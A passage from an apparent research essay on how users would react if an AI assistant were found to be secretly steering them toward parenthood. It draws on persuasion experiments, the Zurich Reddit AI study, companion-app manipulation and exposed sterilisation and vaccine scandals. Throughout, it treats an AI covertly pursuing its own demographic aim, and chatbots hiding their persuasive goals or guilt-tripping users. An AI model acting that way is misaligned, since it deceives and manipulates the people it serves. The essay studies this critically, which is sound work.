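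The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from the group with the tags and found only 13 that were hostile. Only 4.6% of the messages challenged the chatbot's motives, while 28.4% argued with what it had said. Another 40.5% showed no resistance, but perhaps a third of the messages came before the first warning. The participants were also being paid to send at least seven messages, which gave those who would otherwise have quit in disgust a reason to stay.

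*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which showing people a chatbot's instructions beforehand halved its effect on their views. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign and had orders to conceal that it was trying to persuade them. A third of the participants saw no notice beforehand, and their support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100. Another third saw a prominent label saying that they were dealing with an AI, which made no difference, presumably because almost everyone already knew. The rest saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the order to conceal its goal, and their support rose by only 6.3 points. Revealing the instructions reduced persuasion by an estimated 6.83 points compared with the label alone.

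People who had read the instructions found the conversation more manipulative, argued back more, and felt colder towards the chatbot. They also thought worse of the campaign's methods and favoured stronger penalties against it. Yet anger did not clearly rise, and averaged below 2 on a seven-point scale in all three groups. This pattern fits persuasion knowledge better than reactance. Supporters of a policy were generally less angry than opponents, but reading the instructions did not detectably affect supporters and opponents differently. This is a slight reason to doubt that people who favour larger families would be much more forgiving of an AI that had secretly promoted them.

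In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), the experimenters likewise warned people before a chatbot tried to change their minds, and in one study they told some participants the chatbot's specific motives. The intervention helped protect people against the chatbot's persuasion.

All three experiments warned people before the persuasion had finished, so they are a poor guide to how people would feel if they learned about it years later. They are a better guide to how well the assistant could persuade people once the steering became public, because users who had heard the news would also have been warned. If the results carried over, the assistant would keep between a fifth and a half of its power to persuade those users. That range comes from only two experiments on other subjects, and people may stop paying attention to a warning they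 see every day.

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, hid the means of persuasion but not the aim. Their 24 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and argued with a chatbot that openly disagreed with them. In some conversations, the chatbot secretly received their heart rate and pupil size and was instructed to adapt its tone. On a seven-point scale, participants rated it 3.75 for persuasiveness when it had this information and 2.33 when it did not. After the experimenters told them about the sensing, they gave lower ratings, and the gap between the two conditions shrank to a third of a point. But their opinions moved towards the chatbot's about as much as before.

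These results are weak evidence that people can rate a persuader lower and still be persuaded. The disclosure always came halfway through the session, so tiredness or boredom could also explain the lower ratings, and with 24 people the study could easily have missed a real change in how far opinions moved.

### The adviser and the choice

People in these experiments seem to turn against the adviser more than against the choice. Smith and colleagues report the gaps between their two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much answers typically vary from person to person. The gap was 0.84 for ratings of the chatbot's good intentions and 0.52 for whether participants planned to act on its advice. In the book experiment, which measured a choice involving money, most keepers did not change their decision. The comparison is rough, because giving somebody a lower rating on a questionnaire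 takes almost no effort, while changing a decision takes at least a little.

This pattern needn't be irrational. Suppose the woman starts out thinking it equally likely that she would be glad of having a child and that she wouldn't. Suppose also that a fair assistant gives encouraging answers to 70% of the women who would be glad and to 30% of those who wouldn't. An encouraging answer should then raise her estimate from 50% to 70%. The tilted assistant from the previous section, which encourages 55% of users instead of 50%, turns one discouraging answer in ten into an encouraging one. It therefore encourages 73% of the women who would be glad and 37% of the others, and its encouragement should raise her estimate to

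0.73 ÷ (0.73 + 0.37) ≈ 66%.

When she learns about the tilt, she should therefore lower her estimate from 70% to 66%, which would rarely change a decision. If she learned she was one of the nearly undecided users whom the assistant encouraged 80% of the time, the same calculation would lower it to 55%, which might change her decision. These numbers are invented, and a woman who already has a child knows far more about whether she is glad than any assistant could tell her. But someone in her position could reasonably think less of the assistant without changing her mind about children, because she has learned mostly about the assistant.

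I would be wary of extending the pattern much further. In the book experiment, the choice was worth a few dollars, and people made it only minutes before the debriefing. People often come to defend large decisions they can't undo, which would make parents even less likely than shoppers to renounce their choice. But a parent who was already unhappy could blame the AI, and nobody in these experiments had suffered anything serious enough to blame on a chatbot.

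### An experiment on people who had not agreed to one

People in these studies may have reacted calmly partly because they had all signed up for research. Salvi and colleagues recruited only people who had agreed in advance to studies involving deception. By contrast, researchers at the University of Zurich tried AI persuasion on people who had not agreed to take part in a study.

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview without disclosing that AI had written them. The Reddit forum has several million members, who post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. Some of the comments were written as if by a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter. For others, a model first guessed the poster's age, sex and politics from earlier posts, and tailored the argument to fit. Members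 gave more than a hundred of the comments a "delta", the forum's mark for having changed someone's mind. The researchers told the moderators about the experiment only after it had finished.

When the moderators announced the experiment in April 2025, many members were furious. The moderators called it psychological manipulation, complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. Reddit's chief lawyer called the experiment deeply wrong, both morally and legally, and threatened legal action. The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI comments, but maintained that the subject was important enough to justify it. They later decided not to publish.

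This is the closest case to a public exposure of covert AI persuasion, and people reacted far more strongly than any laboratory participants did. Some of the difference comes from the invented rape victim and the other false identities, which were much cruder deceptions than an AI speaking a little warmly about parenthood. People who post angry comments also don't represent everyone who read the news. But the members belonged to a real community, had shared their opinions sincerely with strangers, and could be angry together.

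They were angry mostly at the researchers and the university. There seem to be no figures on how many of the people who had awarded a delta went back to their old opinion, or even considered it. The researchers defended themselves as a guardian AI would, by saying that they had acted for the public good, but this did little to calm anyone.

### When people love the chatbot

Forum members were at least deceived by accounts they didn't know, whereas a companion chatbot may have talked to its user every night for a year. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,506 of the top-ranked posts on a Reddit forum where more than 27,000 members discuss their AI partners. Many of these relationships began by accident, while people were using a chatbot for something practical. The assistant in the running example could gain devoted users in the same way, after they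 came to it for help with their tax forms.

One of the forum's main themes was grief after a company updated a model. In the best-known early case, the maker of the companion app Replika abruptly stopped its chatbots from engaging in erotic role-play in February 2023. Users mourned, and some described their companions as lobotomised. Moderators of a user forum posted links to suicide-prevention services, and the company restored the old behaviour for existing users the following month. In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, then brought it back for paying users within days because so many people protested. People protested again when OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT for good in February 2026. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) cites research showing that users can experience the withdrawal of such a model as betrayal, cruelty, or the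 death of someone irreplaceable.

These cases mainly show how deep users' feelings go, since nobody in them discovered a hidden aim. Users mostly blamed the company and treated the companion as its victim. Someone who learned that her companion had been steering her towards motherhood could excuse it in the same way if the company had ordered the steering. If the AI had come up with the plan itself, she would need another excuse, perhaps that it had cared about her and wanted her to have a family.

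AI companions have also manipulated users directly. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps. The chatbots answered about 40% of them with guilt, a hint that the user would miss something, or a similar tactic. In experiments with American adults, such replies kept people talking up to 14 times as long or as often, depending on the measure. Curiosity and anger explained this better than enjoyment did. The replies also made people more inclined to leave the app and speak badly of it, especially when the language was needy or coercive.

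So people can resent a chatbot's manipulation and still keep talking to it. Figures on continued use after an exposure therefore need careful reading, since they would include resentful users as well as forgiving ones. The manipulation in these farewells was fairly obvious from the tone, and most of the participants had no attachment to the chatbot. With a gentle slant, people would find less to resent in the conversation itself and more in the discovery that someone had concealed it.

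Chen and Hiniker studied 16 young adults who were or had been in a romance with an AI. Several relationships broke down when the companion lost its continuity or began to seem inadequate, but people often returned to it later or came to understand it differently. Some said it was like a drug they couldn't quit. Ten of the 16 were still in the relationship when they took part, and people who had left in disgust were probably less likely to volunteer, so the study may make forgiveness look more common than it is.

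Researchers who study customers have long asked whether attachment to a company makes a betrayal feel worse ("love becomes hate") or easier to excuse ("love is blind"). In *Customer betrayal and retaliation* (2008), Grégoire and Fisher studied people who had complained about poor service. They found that customers who had been closer to the company felt more betrayed by unfair treatment. If people respond to AI companions in the same way, the most attached users would be the most hurt to learn that they had been steered. They would also have the most to lose by leaving, and some would probably stay and look for reasons to forgive. No study of companion users seems to have measured which reaction is more common.

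### Does it help if the AI meant well?

The hidden aim in these experiments was usually to sell something, win an argument or do harm, whereas a guardian AI could say it was trying to save humanity. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing that defence. The researchers gave 1,035 British and American participants a chatbot for everyday advice, and varied whether it had a hidden aim and whether that aim was harmful or prosocial. With a lonely user, for instance, the harmful version encouraged dependence on the chatbot, while the prosocial one offered support that left the user free to decide. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the hidden aim and asked participants how far they agreed that it was morally wrong.

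That question could have been very informative, but the published analysis covers how far beliefs moved and whether language models can predict it. The question also asked about the chatbot's aim, not about hiding that aim. People might find it harmless to want more births and still object to an assistant that concealed this from them. The prosocial chatbot was also supposed to serve the user's own wellbeing, whereas the guardian AI largely fits a case that Shen and colleagues describe, in which steering someone away from a considered personal choice may benefit the population and still be paternalistic towards her.

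The evidence is better on people who lie to each other. *Paternalistic lies* (Lupoli, Levine and Greenberg, 2018) reports seven studies, with 2,260 participants, of lies that are meant to help but rest on a guess about what the other person would want. People appreciated lies that clearly benefited them but punished the ones based on a guess. They doubted that the liar meant well, felt the lie had violated their autonomy, and thought the liar had misjudged their preferences. The dislike persisted even when the lie had brought them the outcome they preferred. By analogy, the woman might be glad to have her child and still resent the assistant.

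In Chicago Booth's *When lying helps, and when it hurts*, Levine says people welcome deception when they agree that it makes them better off, as when it earns them money, or when they have already told the liar that they want it. Neither condition holds for the woman, because people disagree about whether parenthood would make them better off, and she never asked the assistant to shield her from the truth. On Target's *When Is It OK to Lie?* reports an example from Lupoli that is closer to this case, in which officials hide a security threat to prevent public panic. But the officials' lie is at least meant to protect the people who hear it. The assistant steers the woman for the sake of people who don't exist yet, so its deception can't be justified as being for her own good.

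The reaction might be milder here because the assistant told her nothing false, and people often judge a misleading omission less harshly than a lie. Some people might also respect the aim of keeping humanity going more than a friend's wish to spare their feelings. Nobody seems to have tested either possibility with an AI.

The assistant could also explain that it meant well. According to Lupoli and colleagues, liars who say this repair some of the harm, but not all of it. An explanation given only after journalists uncovered the steering would presumably repair less, since people already doubt the intentions of those who deceive them for their own good.

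Stopping the steering might not restore trust either. *Should Benevolent Deception be Allowed in EHMI?* (2025) describes an experiment on external displays, which self-driving cars can use to signal what they are about to do to people nearby. The researchers told some participants that the display might deceive them, and those participants trusted it less than the others did, whether or not it actually deceived them. An assistant that had stopped steering users would face the same problem, because its answers about children would look much like the ones it gave before.

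## What happened when hidden reproductive and health programmes were exposed?

Most experiments on hidden AI persuasion measured how people felt within an hour or so of finding out, so they can't show whether individuals or whole populations stay away for years. The best evidence on that comes from health programmes in which a state hid something from patients and the public later found out.

### Peru's sterilisation campaign

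In the mid-1990s President Alberto Fujimori of Peru set out to reduce poverty by getting poor families to have fewer children. His government offered free contraception, sent mobile clinics into the countryside and set monthly targets for sterilisations. *Policymaking, Trust, and the Demand for Public Services* (León-Ciliotta, Zejcirovic and Fernandez, 2025) reports that health workers sterilised more than 260,000 women between 1996 and 2000, many of them allegedly without consent. Some women reported that staff had lied to them, had not told them that the operation was permanent, or had threatened to withhold their benefits.

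It is uncertain how many women were sterilised without informed consent. An official registry lists 6,794 victims, while some campaigning organisations estimated that only about a tenth of the sterilised women had given informed consent. Molina Serra (2017), who worked with affected families and health staff, calls the operations "not always voluntary" in *(Forced) Sterilization in Peru* and objects to accounts that treat every woman as a passive victim.

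The government ran the programme publicly but hid the pressure behind it. In January 1998 the deputy health minister denied that his ministry set goals for family planning. But in August 1997 the health minister had written to Fujimori that staff had performed 64,831 sterilisations in seven months, 43% of the year's goal of 150,000. León-Ciliotta and colleagues reproduce the letter in their online appendix. Fujimori tightly controlled the press, so the abuses got little coverage until his government fell. The next government announced an investigation in September 2001, and a year later the head of a congressional inquiry brought charges against Fujimori and three of his health ministers.

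León-Ciliotta and colleagues wanted to know what the disclosure did to people's use of health services. They took the municipalities with registered victims, about a fifth of the total, and followed them and the rest through surveys of some 330,000 women between 1991 and 2017. They then calculated

effect of disclosure = (change in affected municipalities) − (change in other municipalities).

The subtraction removes any change that happened across Peru, including disgust at Fujimori's other scandals, which came out at about the same time. It works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed alike. The surveys from before 2001 show no sign that they were already diverging.

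León-Ciliotta and colleagues report in slides on the paper that, after the disclosure, contraceptive use in the affected municipalities fell by 4.7 percentage points relative to the others. About 55% of the women surveyed used contraception, so roughly one user in twelve gave it up or never started. The women also had more children, although the programme had been meant to reduce births. An index of antenatal and delivery care fell by 0.115 standard deviations, as more women gave birth at home or without trained help. Child health fell by 0.051 standard deviations on an index of weight, height and recent illness. An earlier version of the paper gives similar figures as falls of about 30% and 36%, but percentages mean little for an index whose average is close to zero.

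The distrust spread to care unrelated to family planning. Among children who had recently been sick, the share whose mothers took them to a public clinic or hospital fell by 6.3 percentage points, compared with an average of 37%. Private care made up for only about half of the fall. The results for contraception, maternity care and child health stayed the same when the researchers excluded every woman who had been sterilised, so the campaign's direct victims can't explain them.

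The effects on contraception, maternity care and child health lasted at least 17 years, until the data end in 2017. The gaps in contraceptive use and maternity care grew over time, but the gap in child health did not. The gap in contraceptive use more than doubled between 2004 and 2017. One reason may be that Peruvians kept hearing about the sterilisations. Molina Serra describes how the subject returned in the presidential campaigns of 2011 and 2016, when Fujimori's daughter Keiko was a candidate.

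Some of these estimates are shaky. The campaign concentrated on poor, rural places with high fertility, which might have developed differently anyway. When the researchers allowed for this, the fall in contraceptive use shrank from 4.7 points to 1.2, which could be due to chance, although a measure that accounted for the number of victims still showed a modest fall. The effect on child health hardly changed. The registry opened only in 2015, so it may partly reflect where women were angriest. When the researchers replaced it with sterilisations that women had reported in surveys, they again found that women used less contraception and maternity care.

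Mothers also did not reject medicine altogether. Most childhood vaccination rates held steady. Only tuberculosis vaccination declined, and because babies usually get that vaccine soon after birth, the decline may just reflect more births at home.

### Why Fujimori's supporters matter

After the Tuskegee study was exposed, the people who turned away from doctors were mainly older Black men living near the site, who resembled the victims. In Peru, women who spoke Quechua, an indigenous language, showed no clear fall in their use of contraception or maternity care after the abuses there were exposed. This is surprising given the Tuskegee pattern, because these women made up almost half of the registered victims. Perhaps many of them had known about the abuses long before newspapers reported them.

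The fall came almost entirely from municipalities where Fujimori's party had won at least the median share of the vote, about 26%, in the 1998 local elections. Elsewhere the effects were close to zero. León-Ciliotta and colleagues conclude that disappointed supporters drove the result. These supporters had reasons to be grateful to Fujimori, who had inherited inflation of several thousand per cent. Under him, poverty fell and public services reached places that had lacked them.

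The Peruvian result suggests that years of good service would make users less forgiving of a guardian AI if they discovered the steering. This is plausible because people who never trusted a clinic have no trust to withdraw. The AI could only steer users who trust it, since people who distrust chatbots don't ask them whether they would regret not having a child. If Peru is a guide, those trusting users are the ones it would lose.

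The evidence for this reading has weaknesses. The researchers had voting data for municipalities, not for individual women. When they tested several explanations at once, support for Fujimori still predicted the fall in maternity care but no longer predicted the fall in contraception. Disappointed supporters also didn't always abandon his party. Where there were 10% more registered victims, the party's vote share was only 0.6% lower, and in 2016 Keiko Fujimori, who disputed the number of victims, lost the presidency by less than one percentage point. Some supporters evidently chose to disbelieve the story, as some people devoted to an AI companion probably would.

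Replacing the government did not bring people back either. In surveys, people in the affected municipalities were more mistrustful of the public administration, and probably of the government and the courts, but there was no clear change in their trust in the president, Congress or the parties. Peruvians seem to have blamed public institutions more than the politicians running them. An AI company could retire the model that had done the steering, but if users reacted in the same way, they would also distrust a successor with the same name.

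### India's Emergency

India's government had done much less to hide its campaign. In June 1975 Indira Gandhi's government declared a state of emergency, jailed its opponents and censored the press. According to *When Sterilizations Lower Immunizations* (Pelras and Renk, 2022), the authorities sterilised more than eight million people in 1976–77, most of them men. They sterilised 1.7 million in September 1976 alone. Teachers, tax collectors and police officers had sterilisation quotas in some states, and public servants who fell short could lose their pay or their jobs.

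People in the villages knew what was happening, but censorship kept the full extent out of the newspapers. It came out afterwards, when a commission under the judge J. C. Shah collected 1,690 reports of deaths and more than 110,000 reports of operations on people who should have been exempt, such as the unmarried.

Gandhi's Congress party lost the election of March 1977, and it was more likely to lose in the states with the most coercion. Sterilisations fell to fewer than a million in the following year. Before the Emergency, about three-quarters of sterilisations had been vasectomies, but men never came back in such numbers, and women have had most of the operations since. The end of the quotas and threats would have made the numbers plunge even if everybody had still trusted the clinics, so the fall is not clear evidence of lost trust.

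Pelras and Renk therefore looked at childhood vaccination, which nobody had forced on people. They compared children born after the campaign turned coercive with their older siblings, in states that had overshot their sterilisation targets by different amounts. In states that had performed twice their target number of sterilisations, the later children were 17% less likely to have had any vaccine and 34% less likely to have had the triple vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. They estimate that six million fewer children in total had the triple vaccine. The 17% figure is fairly solid, but the 34% figure isn't, because with only 16 states to compare, a difference that large between siblings would turn up by chance more than one time in five.

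They also cite later work that links coercion in the 1970s to lower vaccination rates and less trust in government doctors today. In 2002, when polio spread across northern India, parents heard a rumour that the polio drops would secretly sterilise their children. Nobody knows where the rumour began, but it was believable in a country that had lived through the Emergency.

### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

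In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, and wanted DNA from the children there to confirm it. It recruited a doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers to vaccinate local children against hepatitis B. The workers did not know they were helping spies. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. The Guardian revealed the ruse in July 2011, two months after American forces killed bin Laden.

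The Pakistani Taliban used the exposure to tell parents that health workers were CIA agents and that polio vaccination was a plot to sterilise Muslims. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust?*, compared children born before and after these events in districts with different levels of support for Islamist parties. In districts at the 90th percentile of support, vaccination rates fell 23% to 39% relative to districts at the 10th percentile.

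Vaccination teams had been about as active in both kinds of district, so the change came mainly from parents. They also took sick children to formal doctors less often and relied more on informal doctors and traditional birth attendants. In an earlier version of the paper, Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann estimate that polio then rose by an extra 0.8 cases per district for each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, about as many cases as the average district had to begin with.

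Once parents knew that the CIA had used a vaccination campaign as cover, they found it easier to believe a rumour that vaccines were meant to sterilise girls, even though the CIA's secret had nothing to do with fertility. Vaccination then fell more among girls than among boys. If people discovered that an AI had secretly been encouraging them to have children, the rumours would hardly stop there, because people would want to know what else it had been encouraging.

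Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann can't separate the effect of the news from that of the propaganda, and they measure differences between districts, not how far vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole. Their result is compatible with Peru's, though different kinds of people reacted. In Peru, people lost faith in a government they had voted for. In Pakistan, the reaction was strongest among people who sympathised with America's enemies and had presumably never thought well of the CIA, and a hostile movement used a true story to discredit vaccinators who had done nothing wrong. A guardian AI has both admirers and enemies, so its admirers could lose faith in it and its enemies could use the exposure to discredit it.

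### A false rumour in Nigeria

Nigeria's polio vaccination programme had no hidden reproductive purpose, but in July 2003 Datti Ahmed, a physician who led the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, claimed to have evidence that the oral vaccine contained "anti-fertility substances". Five northern states suspended vaccination. *Listening to the rumours* (Ghinai, Willott and colleagues, 2013) describes how four resumed within a few months, while Kano waited about a year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nigerian Islamists veto vaccines* reported that Kano's government claimed a scientific panel had found dangerous levels of female hormones in the vaccine, although the World Health Organization had certified it as safe.

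UN News (2004) reported that by August 2004 the virus had spread from northern Nigeria to ten African countries that had been free of polio, and that sub-Saharan Africa had recorded 483 cases, up from 95 in the same period of 2003. Nigeria's own cases rose from 202 in 2002 to 1,143 in 2006. Responding to the outbreaks cost more than $500 million. The boycott may not account for all of that, since only 4% of children in northern Nigeria had a full course of vaccinations in 2003 and the virus would have had plenty of hosts anyway.

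Kano's governor, Ibrahim Shekarau, said that it was better to sacrifice up to ten children to polio than to let possibly millions of girls become infertile. If the vaccine had caused infertility, as he claimed to believe, his comparison would have been right. Few accusations are as damaging as secretly interfering with whether people have children, and they can make a known benefit such as protection from polio look trivial.

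So suspicion alone can do the damage, though people in northern Nigeria had reasons to be suspicious. In 1996, during a meningitis outbreak, the American company Pfizer had run a drug trial in Kano, allegedly without ethical approval or informed consent, and several children died. A court case over it began in April 2003, three months before the boycott, and Ahmed cited the drug trial when he called for vaccination to stop. The Iraq war had also just begun, and many northerners distrusted a federal government led by a southern Christian. One emir asked why Nigerian children should take an oral vaccine that was not good enough for American ones. His question was fair, because many polio-free countries had switched to a more expensive vaccine. The oral one contains live virus and in rare cases causes paralysis.

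An AI could face the same kind of accusation without having steered anybody. Musk's announcement that xAI would program its AI to raise the birth rate could make people more likely to suspect any chatbot that says something positive about babies, just as the Pfizer trial made people in Kano more suspicious.

Even if people will suspect an AI anyway, actually steering them makes the suspicion harder to answer. To end the boycott, politicians bought vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country, and Shekarau had his own daughter vaccinated in public. They could do this safely because the rumour was false. The developers of a chatbot that had not steered people could likewise let their harshest critics choose who tests it, but if it had, those testers might find the proof. Honesty may not end all suspicion, since Ghinai and colleagues found that Nigerian parents were still refusing the vaccine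 ten years later.

### How far this carries over to an AI

One objection to this comparison is that an assistant that speaks slightly warmly about parenthood wrongs people much less seriously than a surgeon with a sterilisation quota. The woman in the running example could always say no, and nobody touched her, threatened her or told her anything false. If she has a child, she may well be glad of it, whereas many of the Peruvian women lost the chance to have another. We would therefore expect people to react less strongly to the assistant.

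People might still react for a long time. The children in Abbottabad received a vaccine, and the vaccine in Kano was not part of a plot. Yet parents in both countries refused a medicine that would have protected their children, because they believed someone had a hidden purpose. But both rumours were about bodily harm, and a chatbot can't secretly sterilise anyone. None of the four cases involved a secret that people knew to be only advice.

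The reaction should also be milder because the aim is more births. Poor or minority communities can easily see a hidden programme to reduce their numbers as an attack on them, and some of the governments concerned gave them good reason. Encouraging people to have children is harder to portray as an attack, unless the system encouraged only some groups. The guardian AI that is hardest to detect would steer only receptive users, so it might unintentionally favour one religion or class, and its critics would not believe this was an accident.

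People can also leave a chatbot more easily than a public clinic. A mother in the Peruvian highlands who no longer trusted the clinic might have had nowhere else to take a feverish child, and the damage to child health probably came partly from that. Someone who gives up one chatbot can open another within a minute, so exposure would be less dangerous for the user and more dangerous for the AI. If some Peruvians kept using the clinic because they often had no good alternative, a comparable loss of trust would drive away a larger share of an AI's users.

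The AI case is worse in other respects. A woman sterilised without her consent can usually prove that she had the operation, but a mother who had asked a chatbot for advice couldn't prove that the advice was why she had a child. On the rough numbers used earlier, the steering would lead one woman in a hundred to have a child she would not otherwise have had. Many other mothers would wonder whether they were that one, and their children might wonder too. So the number of people who felt wronged could be far larger than the number whose lives the steering had changed.

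The steering would also have taken place in conversations that people thought were private. Peru's health workers set up a clinic in the village for a few days and left, but the assistant would have been available every evening, and some users would have told it things about their marriages that no official had ever heard. A user looking back on those conversations would have much more to reinterpret than a patient remembering a single clinic visit. Indian voters could at least vote out the government responsible, whereas users couldn't remove an AI unless a state or company did it for them.

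The studies don't show how large the overall loss would be. Those from Peru, India and Pakistan all compare places where people had more reason to react with places where they had less, so they leave out any change common to both. If all of Peru became warier of doctors after 2001, the 4.7-point figure would not include that change. An exposed AI would have users in every town, with no unaffected district for comparison, so its total loss could be much larger than these figures even if each person reacted less strongly.

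Economists are also more likely to study a scandal that had consequences than one that people forgot. In 2014 Facebook disclosed that it had secretly altered the news feeds of almost 690,000 users for a week to see whether this changed their mood. Many people were outraged, but Facebook kept growing. This case is closer to a chatbot than anything that happened in a clinic, and it suggests that people may be angry for a month and then carry on as before. But most people don't use a news feed to decide whether to have a child, and the experiment did no more to its users than make one week slightly better or worse.

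## Would exposure change how many children people have?

People could stop trusting a guardian AI and still have the children they had planned. Exposure could reduce births in two ways. It would weaken the steering, so births would drop back towards what they would have been without it. It might also put some people off parenthood, which would push births below that level. The first loss can't be bigger than the increase the steering had produced, so its limit depends on how much quiet encouragement can raise births.

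### A minute of information in Italy

In November 2011, researchers randomly divided 1,503 Italian women aged 20 to 40 into three groups for an online survey about childcare. One group read three research findings on the benefits of daycare, including that Norwegians who had attended daycare were more likely to go to college. Another heard the same findings over a one-minute video of small children playing, painting and having lunch. The third got no information. None of the messages suggested having a child, and they made no clear difference to whether women said straight afterwards that they intended to have one. Galasso, Profeta and colleagues report in *The Difficult Case of Persuading Women* that, to their surprise, women who got the information planned to do less paid work.

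Six years later, *The Role of Salience and Memory in Fertility Decisions* (Galasso, 2024) traced 333 of the women and counted the children they had had since. After adjustment for age, earlier plans and other differences, women who had seen either message had an average of 0.109 more children than women who had seen neither. That is large compared with the sample average of 0.294, but if the messages had no effect, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance 7% or 8% of the time. Without the adjustments, the gap was only 0.053, well within the range expected by chance.

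The effect was clearer among women who already had children or wanted them. The messages raised births by 0.191 more among women who in 2011 had intended to have a child within three years than among women with no such plans. The effect also grew by 0.151 for each child a woman already had. Galasso suggests that hearing about thriving children brought to mind warm memories or images of future children, which later helped women act on wishes they already held. They didn't have to remember the message for this to work. When he asked them in 2017 about the benefits of daycare, women who had seen the messages did not clearly know more than those who hadn't.

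This is close to what a guardian AI would aim for, a small intervention that works on receptive people and that they don't remember. But there are good reasons to doubt the result. Galasso lost touch with 78% of the original sample. The paper reports 76 births, while its own average implies about 98 children, and either number is small for comparing subgroups. Both subgroup results only just pass the usual 5% test. They also imply that about a minute of information about daycare led women who intended to have a child to have 0.17 more children on average, which seems far too large an effect, and small studies often overestimate the effects they find.

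In the same analysis, the estimate for childless women who had no plans to have a child went in the opposite direction, at 0.12 fewer children after seeing the messages. That could well be chance, but an assistant that spoke warmly about parenthood to everyone might put off some of the people it was trying to persuade.

### Television and smaller families in Brazil

The evidence from television is stronger, but it concerns a fall in births. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) studied the Brazilian telenovelas that Hess cites as an example of quiet influence. Nearly all of them came from one network, Rede Globo, whose signal reached different parts of the country in different years. In 115 of its telenovelas, 72% of the main female characters aged 50 or under had no children and 21% had one. Brazil's total fertility rate in 1970 was 5.8.

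Women in areas that could receive Globo were about 0.6 percentage points less likely to give birth in a given year, a difference equal to 6% of the average. Two more years of schooling had about the same effect. Births in an area started falling only after the signal arrived, which makes it less likely that Globo had expanded into places where families were already shrinking. The stories themselves seem to have mattered, because parents in areas with Globo were more likely to name their children after characters, and a rival network that showed imported programmes had no clear effect on births.

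If an AI could produce an effect of the same size in the other direction, a total fertility rate of 1.40 would rise to about 1.48. That is much more than the 1.41 in the earlier rough calculation, where each woman asked for advice only once, but still far below 2.1. Even 1.48 may be optimistic. Television drama reached Brazilian women when contraception was spreading and many may already have wanted smaller families. La Ferrara and colleagues found the effect mainly among women over 25, which suggests that the stories helped women decide to stop having children. Deciding to have another child takes much more, usually including a willing partner.

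If exposure ended the steering and had no other effect, births would probably fall by a few per cent at most, and perhaps by too little to measure.

### Does pushing people towards parenthood put them off?

Births would fall further if people reacted against the push itself. Reactance, the urge to reassert a threatened freedom, could make parenthood less attractive to people who felt that someone had tried to choose it for them. There is little direct evidence on this. Xing, Meng and colleagues (2018) tested the opposite case in *Perceived Reproductive Age Constraints Increase Women's Fertility Intentions*, which examined whether women want children more when something limits their freedom to have them.

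In one experiment, 151 childless Chinese students took a timed sorting task that measured how readily they linked children, rather than animals, with pleasant words. Before the task, some read that the best age to have a child was 26, some read that it was 32, and the rest read nothing. Among students who already wanted children fairly strongly, those who read about 26 scored 0.54, compared with 0.07 for those who read nothing. The reading made no clear difference to the other students. In another experiment, married women who imagined a new age limit on childbearing planned to have more children.

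Xing and colleagues interpret this partly as reactance, but a deadline can make people hurry without making them feel defiant, so the result doesn't establish that pressure to have children makes people want fewer. Oddly, the students in the comparison group who most wanted children also showed less liking for them than those who least wanted them, who scored 0.48. The reading may have done little more than bring the keen students back to a normal score.

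China's campaign for more births is a real case of people resenting pressure to have children. In 2021, soon after the government began allowing three children, its family planning association invited the public to submit slogans for the new policy. Zhang's *‘Have babies or go to jail’* quotes a mock entry that threatened prison for anyone who didn't marry or have children. Many women said that slogans wouldn't work on them, according to Yang's *China holds competition for public to come up with three-child policy slogans*. *The Biopolitics of the Three-Child Policy* recounts that the feminist activist Lü Pin urged young people to resist the state passively by refusing to marry and have children.

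Much of the resentment concerns the past. For decades the Chinese government punished people for having too many children, and MERICS, a German institute that studies China, describes the trauma left by forced abortions and sterilisations. *Counting Births, Carrying Memories* (2026), published by the Asian Studies Association of Australia, quotes Mei, a mother of two, on women's position under these changing policies: "we are like a population tool". Women who learned that an AI had counted them towards a birth target might well say the same. The AI would not have forced anyone to have an abortion, but it would have hidden its aim, whereas the Chinese government announced its own.

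It is much harder to show that resentment has lowered China's birth rate. The country's total fertility rate fell to 1.08 in 2022, according to *Fertility anxiety vs. anti-fertility anxiety*. But a survey of almost 250,000 Chinese women, described in SCCEI's *China's Fertility Decline Is Driven by What Women Want*, found that they wanted between 1.6 and 1.85 children on average, depending on their age. Births would have been below replacement even if every woman had had all the children she wanted. Defiance might explain some of the gap between wanting 1.6 children and having 1.08, but careers and money could easily explain all of it. ASAA points to employers who discriminate against women because they might become mothers, and to the earnings that mothers lose.

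Some Chinese evidence counts against a simple boomerang effect. *Examining Women's support for birth encouragement policies in China* (2024) surveyed 616 women and found that those who paid more attention to messages about the benefits of children were more likely to think the messages influenced other people. Women who thought so tended to regard support for the government's policies as normal, and to support them. This is a correlation, and women who like the policies may pay more attention to the messages. *From Social Policy to Parenthood*, by Yang, Kühner and Bao, describes an experiment in the city of Shenyang which found that some forms of openly offered support can raise people's stated intentions to have children, though women and men responded to different forms.

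Lost trust might also reduce births without any defiance. *The mediating role of trust in government in intergenerational transmission*, which used a 2019 survey of 2,340 Chinese adults, linked lower trust in local government to a weaker desire for children among highly educated people. Raising a child means relying on schools, hospitals and the future in general, so people who trust those in charge less may be less willing to do it. Again, this is a correlation, and whatever makes people distrustful could also make them want fewer children. Demographers cited in *Robot Helps When Robot Fits* also found that the link between how many children people say they want and how many they have is quite loose.

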